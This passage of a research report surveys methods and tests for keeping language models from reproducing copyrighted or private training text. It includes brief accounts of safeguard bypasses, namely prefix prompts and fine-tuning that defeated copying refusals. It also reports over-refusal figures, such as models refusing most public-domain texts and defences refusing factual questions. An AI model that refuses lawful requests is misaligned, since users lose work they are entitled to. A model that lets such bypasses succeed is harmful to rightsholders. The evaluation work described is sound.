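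No developer could list every protected passage and its near-duplicates in a web-sized training set, so unlearning seems more practical after a specific complaint, such as one from a novelist who finds a chapter of their book in a chatbot's answers. It is less suited to Mr Hollis's letter, because suppressing the doctor's sentences doesn't necessarily remove Mr Hollis's diagnosis from the model.

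### Edits and steering

Other methods change a small part of the model or intervene while it generates text. Hakimi and colleagues edit the model's weights to suppress one known 20-token passage at a time. In most of their tests, they restored the original weights before making the next edit. A developer would want to keep the edits, so they also tried accumulating them in OLMo 7B.

After 50 passages, the model no longer recited 92% of them under greedy decoding, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had risen from 16.6 to 17.9. After 100 passages, perplexity had more than quadrupled on average. The increase depended heavily on the order of the edits: it was 1.5 in one order and 108 in another.

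REVS, a rival editing method, was much more stable over 100 passages, adding only 2.1 to perplexity, but it left 26% of them recoverable, compared with 3.7% for the other method. A hundred passages of 20 tokens come to about five pages of a novel. Removing the whole first Harry Potter book would take roughly 5,000 such edits, and neither result shows a way to do that.

El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, tried a broader approach that needs no list of passages. They left the original weights unchanged and inserted a new layer just before the step that chooses the next token. During training, the layer adds random noise and is penalized for how much information it passes on. They aimed to let the general sense of a text through while blocking the fine detail needed for exact recall.

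They counted the passages that Llama 3.1 8B would complete exactly with at least 0.1% probability. They also trained an ordinary layer in the same position as the bottleneck, to separate the bottleneck's effect from that of adding a layer.

| Book | Original model | Ordinary added layer | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
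| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 1,264 | 698 | 163 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

For *Animal Farm*, the ordinary layer accounted for 72% of the total reduction, so much of the benefit came from disturbing the model's output rather than limiting information. The bottleneck also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 64.0% to 59.8%, about as much as the ordinary layer did. In Qwen3 8B, the score fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

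El Zein and colleagues call all these books copyrighted, but their status varies. *Animal Farm* is still protected in the United States but no longer in Britain. Dostoevsky's original Russian is out of copyright everywhere, though a recent translation may still be protected. The bottleneck has no information about copyright status, and it would presumably weaken the recall of a software licence too.

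**Steering** changes a model's internal activity as it generates text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* compares the model with a reference model that has seen the training texts less often, measuring how much more probability the model assigns to each correct token. A minority of tokens accounts for a large part of the difference. The method uses those tokens to find a pattern of activity associated with recall, then applies a correction during generation only when that pattern is strong.

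In Pythia 6.9B, this reduced the share of test sequences that the model recited from 89.3% to 7.0%. Perplexity rose by half, from 19.5 to 29.2, which is a serious drawback for a general-purpose model. A more cautious version, which waits for the pattern to appear at two tokens in a row, did less damage but usually allowed more memorised text in the output.

Another test used personal records that the researchers had put into a model's fine-tuning data. The original steering method cut full reproduction from 77% to 1% when each record appeared three times, but only from 100% to 84% when each appeared eight times. Keeping repeated copies of private text out of the data therefore still matters, even if a developer plans to steer the model later.

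The reference comparison is well suited to private details. If a model has learned someone's phone number, most of its advantage over the reference model will fall on the digits. But the advantage will also fall mostly on "Tuesday" in the report of the bridge closure and on "weevils" in the sentence about Ida. Steering would treat these two words alike, even though "Tuesday" is a fact the model is free to repeat and "weevils" is part of the novelist's expression. The paper warns that a large advantage at a single token can reflect legitimate learning.

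These methods generally leave the suppressed text in the weights, and later training can bring it back, as Liu and colleagues found with commercial models. Suppression alone therefore does little to help a developer who is worried about a ruling like the one in Munich, where the court treated lyrics memorised in the weights as copies.

### Filters on the output

A filter blocks matching text without changing the model. Hakimi and colleagues cite MemFree, which prevents a model from writing sequences found in its training set. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of, say, ten tokens on a blocked list. If so, the model must choose a different one.

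The length of the run is a compromise. A short run makes the filter interfere with ordinary phrases. A run of ten only requires one token in every ten to differ, so a passage that is 90% identical may still pass. A run of 50 would allow a good-sized quotation, which might suit a book review but not a collection of song lyrics.

Two other methods adjust the model's predictions instead of checking a list, and both mainly disrupt sequences of words. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common grammatical words, such as "of" and "the", from a smaller model, which interrupts a memorised sentence at those words. CP-Fuse combines the predictions of different models.

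That is why filters miss retellings, such as a close paraphrase of the sentence about Ida. In COPYBENCH, blocking phrases from protected novels stopped most literal copying but not the copying of events, since a model can still describe the same event in its own words.

To catch retellings, a filter would have to compare meaning. It might store a list of each novel's distinctive events and use another model to check whether an answer contains them. This would probably block many innocent stories, since the model used for this in COPYBENCH often marked events that human checkers didn't find. The filter would also need to recognise book reviews and parodies, where the user may have a right to discuss the plot in detail. For now, such a check seems better suited to sending doubtful answers for review than to blocking them.

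One advantage of filters is that a developer can change the list at any time. A book's text can come off the list the day its copyright expires, and the text of a licence need never go on it. The list can also differ by country, as it would need to for *Animal Farm*. But a filter protects only a model the developer runs itself, not one released with open weights.

### Whether a model could learn the principle

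Each of these methods relies on something simpler than the copyright line, such as a list of texts or whether a passage is memorised. A model that understood the line could apply it to an unlisted book. Research on training models to behave ethically gives some idea of how this might work.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved a model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from what the test involves. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

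By analogy, a developer could train a model to advise editors and novelists on what they may borrow, and to explain why. *Nichols*, *Feist* and *Baker* would serve as worked examples with reasons. The developer could then test whether the model also became more careful about its own writing. Training on pairs like ParaPO's would be equivalent to training on the test cases.

A rule trained in after pretraining may not generalize. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained not to recite a novel might likewise give excellent advice about it, but recite it when someone asks for a bedtime story.

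Recitation may also be harder to influence than an ethical choice. In a dilemma, the model can consider its options before answering. When it recites a memorised passage, it produces one token at a time and may never consider whether the words are someone else's. ParaPO is somewhat encouraging because it shows that training can make a model respond differently to memorised text and to a paraphrase. A model will also often know who wrote a well-known passage and roughly when. Combining that knowledge with the ability to tell memorised text from a paraphrase would be a further step, and in the privacy experiments described earlier, models could recognise a norm internally and still break it.

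ParaPO and Quote-Tuning don't test this, because neither trains a model to treat texts differently according to whether their content is idea or expression. An experiment could test it by keeping the preference loss and changing the preference pairs. Each of the four sample texts needs a different pair.

| Sample text | Answer to prefer | Answer to reject |
|---|---|---|
| News report | The same facts in new words | The reporter's exact sentences |
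| Novel passage | A general account of the theme, or a short quotation on request | The full passage, or a close retelling |
| Software licence | The exact text | Any rewording |
| Medical letter | General information about type 1 diabetes | Anything that connects Mr Hollis with the diagnosis |

ParaPO's pairs match only the first row, and its reversed pairs, with copying allowed, match the third. The second row is the hardest to write because someone has to decide how general an account of the novel must be, and a lawyer might decide that differently for each book.

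The experiment would also have to prevent the model from using how well it remembers a passage to tell whether the passage is protected. The researchers could insert protected and unprotected passages into the training data in equal numbers of copies, as the Hubble team did with other texts, and then test the model on authors whose work appeared in none of the pairs. If the model still recited the unprotected passages and withheld the protected ones, it would have learned more than a rule against reciting whatever it remembers.

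The model might still have learned only to judge by how old a text sounds. Most novels in the public domain are old, so "recite old-fashioned prose" would give the right answer nearly every time. A model following that rule would recite a modern novel written in Victorian style and refuse to recite a licence drafted last year, so the test set would need many texts of both kinds.

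## Writing a specification and testing whether a model meets it

Training labels, preference pairs and filter lists all depend on a written rule. The specification below covers the four invented texts and treats each as an example of its kind. Its limits are choices, and no court has approved them.

### A specification for four texts

| Text | The model may state | The model may quote | Who decides doubtful cases |
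|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Every fact, in new words | Up to 35 words per answer, naming the source | The model rephrases; a copyright reviewer settles complaints |
| Novel passage | Theme, technique, premise and outcome, and a distinctive detail where the discussion needs it, but no scene-by-scene retelling | Up to 35 words per conversation and a tenth of the whole work, within a discussion of it | The model gives the more general account; the copyright reviewer settles disputes |
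| Software licence | What each term means | The whole text, exactly, with its version | A program checks the publisher's copy; if it finds no match, the model admits it has no exact text |
| Medical letter | General facts about type 1 diabetes, and nothing about Mr Hollis | Nothing | The model declines; a privacy officer decides |

The 35-word limit is just below the usual minimum for memorisation tests, so nearly every breach will also be long enough to suggest memorisation. After *Infopaq*, reproducing even 11 words may require a legal exception in the EU. *LLMs and Memorization* explains that the EU exception for quotation applies only when the quotation serves a new text, for example by supporting a point, so adding quotation marks is not enough.

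The novel's limit covers the whole conversation because a user could keep asking for the next 35 words. The one-tenth limit protects short poems. The invented news report has only 23 words, so the model could quote all of it. This is tolerable because the report contains almost no protected expression.

The letter also needs a rule about how to refuse. Saying "I can't discuss Mr Hollis's diagnosis" would reveal that he has a diagnosis. The model should answer questions about him exactly as it would answer questions about a person who doesn't exist.

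The specification covers what a model learned in training, but chatbots also fetch news articles while answering. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the EU's Court of Justice on a Hungarian dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot. It treats this fetching as an online use of a press publication, which involves a separate right that EU law gives press publishers. The opinion doesn't bind the Court, but a developer should still include a separate clause for fetched articles in the specification.

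### Fixed rules and judgment

The clauses on the letter and the licence are fixed rules. Nobody can undo a disclosure about Mr Hollis, and a stranger may invent a persuasive reason for wanting one. A ban without exceptions protects him, but it also makes the model wrongly refuse some requests, such as one from his new doctor. For the licence, a program can compare two texts exactly, so judgment would only add errors.

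The case for a fixed quotation limit is weaker. Such a limit treats all users alike and lets a tester count breaches, but it would stop a critic from quoting a 40-word sentence even when the law allows it, and would permit a very short quotation that captures the heart of a work. If the model judged each quotation instead, two users could get different answers to the same request, and a tester would have no clear standard. A fixed limit seems better as a default, and the reviewer could raise it for a service such as a research tool for literary scholars.

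Retelling needs judgment because no word count separates a fair account of a novel from one that takes too much. The specification can give examples from both ends of Learned Hand's ladder of abstraction. The model may write that a widow hides her husband's letters and eventually has to face her grief, but it may not retell every scene in order. The reviewer can then add each disputed case to the examples.

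### What the EU code asks for

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out the copyright commitments of companies that sign the EU's voluntary code. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against such uses in the documentation. Both commitments apply even if another company builds the final product.

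Signatories must also put someone in charge of their copyright policy, give rightsholders a contact point and deal with complaints within a reasonable time. The copyright reviewer in the specification could do this work.

The code sets no match length, number of trials or limit on wrong refusals. Communia (2025) points out that the final version dropped a measure aimed at memorisation in the model itself, so an output filter may be enough to comply. The word "proportionate" is the code's only basis for objecting to a model that refuses every request for a poem. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) promises a study of ways to prevent infringing outputs "without affecting legitimate uses". The study will inform how companies apply this part of the code.

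Following the code is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, but it does not amount to complying with EU copyright law. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act against model providers since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

### Choosing texts for the test

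The test needs five kinds of material.

- *Famous protected works*, which the model is most likely to have memorised.
- *Obscure protected works*, chosen at random from the training data, because results for bestsellers don't carry over to other books.
- *Public-domain works and licences*, which the model should reproduce on request.
- *Works published after training*, which the model can't have memorised.
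- *Factual questions about the same works*, which the model should answer.

A tester should use invented medical letters instead of real ones. The developer can put some of them into the training data, hold others back, and check that the model responds the same way to questions about the people in both sets.

*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of both copying and wrong refusals. It uses 50 protected books, 100 protected song lyrics, 100 public-domain books and 100 public-domain poems, plus 20 books whose status varies by country. Claude 3 Haiku refused 75% of requests for the public-domain books and 81% for the poems, while GPT-4o refused about 2% of each. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 17% of requests for public-domain books but none for protected ones. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results mainly illustrate what such a test can reveal.

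Works published after training show how often a model matches a text by chance. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The tester scores how easily the model produces the text in question, and does the same for $N$ comparable texts it never saw. If $m$ of those controls score at least as high as the text, the tester calculates

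$$\hat p = \frac{m+1}{N+1}$$

A small $\hat p$ is evidence of memorisation, but a large one isn't evidence against it. With 99 controls, $\hat p$ can't fall below 1%, so a tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

Comparing training passages with unseen ones matters most for short matches. When OLMo 2 32B had to supply only ten tokens, it correctly completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also 1.84% of passages that weren't in that data. About a quarter of the apparent cases of memorization were therefore false positives.

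A new book is an imperfect control because it may quote older text, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) warns. The tester should remove such quotations before using the book.

### Four scores

The tester records the longest continuous passage the model copied and the total amount it copied, including text copied with small changes. Anything over the quotation limit counts as a failure.

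To test whether a model reproduces a novel's plot or structure, someone first lists the novel's distinctive events and details, leaving out stock elements. A second model checks the answers for them, and people check a sample. Running the same check on novels published after training shows how often it finds false matches. The tester should also ask for translations, because a French version of the sentence about Ida would share almost no words with the original. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) did this with 12 models that accept images.

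To measure how many facts the model recalls correctly, testers ask it about works in its training data, for example why the county closed the bridge. They also ask about works it never saw, to measure how many answers it can guess.

**Lawful requests wrongly refused** include those for an old poem, the full licence, a short quotation from the novel and general advice about diabetes.

The tester should set a pass mark for each of the four scores in advance and report the scores separately. A model that refuses everything gets perfect marks on the first two and fails the other two, and an average would hide those failures.

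Haviv and colleagues suggest asking further questions about any output that looks too similar, including whether the similarity persists across different prompts and whether it would arise without access to the work. They treat benchmark results as signals that a developer should fix something, not as findings of infringement.

The wording of a request can also change whether a model refuses it. In SHIELD, GPT-4o refused 98% of direct requests for the opening of a protected book, but none of the prompts that gave it the first 50 words. A test should use both kinds of prompt, along with ordinary requests such as one for a bedtime story.

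Instructions also affect whether a model complies. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) gave AI agents commercial tasks in which they could choose protected material. Open-weight models chose it much more often when users told them to disregard the law. Explicit instructions to comply greatly reduced violations in every model family, though people given such instructions still chose protected material less often than any model did.

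### What 3,000 clean answers show

Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability $p$ on each prompt. The chance that it never does so in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No failures in 3,000 trials puts the failure rate below about 0.1%. At 0.1%, a service would fail about a thousand times in a million similar requests.

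The trials have to be independent. A hundred prompts for each of 30 novels are not 3,000 independent trials, because a model that has memorised a novel will probably fail many of the prompts about it. If the model has memorised one novel in 50, a test of 30 randomly chosen novels has about a 55% chance ($0.98^{30}$) of including none of the memorised ones. Even if the model passes on all 30, it could still fail on up to about 9.5% of novels.

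A tester could instead draw 3,000 novels at random and use one randomly chosen prompt for each. Famous novels need a separate test with many prompts per book, because they are a small share of all novels but probably a large share of what users ask for.

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. If all 3,000 prompts were direct requests, the bound would not cover cases where users paste in a first page.

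### How a pass can mislead

**Matching only exact words.** *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five public-domain novels, including *Dracula*, treated them as protected, and compared three defences. The first, contrastive decoding, lowers the probability of words favoured by a small model trained on the same novels. The second, DPO, trains the model to prefer refusals over copied text but still answer factual questions. The third reads the model's internal activity and replaces the answer with a refusal if it detects a request for book content.

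The table shows how much of each passage the model copied when given the preceding text, and how often its answers to plot questions looked copied. An automatic similarity score was used to check 200 of these answers for each defence, and three people judged 50.

| Defence | Wording copied | Plot answers flagged automatically | Plot answers flagged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 5.0% | 48% |
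| Contrastive decoding | 20.3% | 3.5% | 28% |
| DPO | 0.2% | 5.5% | 32% |
| Refusal based on internal activity | 2.9% | 0.5% | 8% |

DPO almost eliminated copied wording, but people still flagged a third of the model's answers about plot, and the automatic plot score missed most of what they flagged. DPO also made the model repeat itself in 58% of its answers to factual questions, though only in 10% for a Mistral model. The third defence got its low scores by refusing 84% of plot questions, and it also refused 16% of factual ones. CopyShield counts any detailed answer about the plot as something to block, whereas the specification above would allow a general answer.

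Without control texts, a test can't distinguish a model that is unable to recite anything from one that can but doesn't. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) prompted seven models for text from 20 protected and 20 public-domain books, and counted the characters in copied runs longer than 160 characters.

| Model | Protected, characters per book | Public domain, characters per book |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 774.5 | 33,034.1 |
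| Llama 2 70B | 697.2 | 1,898.7 |
| OpenGPT-X 7B | 0.3 | 0.0 |

OpenGPT-X copied the least protected text, but it couldn't recite the public-domain books either. GPT-4 and Llama 2 copied similar amounts from protected books, but GPT-4 was much better at distinguishing protected books from public-domain ones. Still, about 7% of GPT-4's answers contained too much protected text, and it refused 18% to 19% of public-domain requests. The comparison treats every summary as lawful, so it would miss one that retells a protected book too closely.

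**A filter can look like trained behaviour.** The same researchers found that older versions of GPT-4 often began a protected passage and stopped after a few words, which suggests that a filter cut them off. Running every prompt with filters on and then off shows whether a filter or the model's training stopped the output.

A filter can also improve the copying score while making the answer worse. Liu and colleagues turned on the MemFree filter and asked Llama 3 for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, and the model mixed Rowling's sentences with invented ones. The specification would require a short quotation or a refusal, so the tester should count a false quotation as a failure.

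Fine-tuning can also remove trained behaviour. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. A developer that offers fine-tuning or releases its model's weights should therefore repeat the test on a fine-tuned copy.
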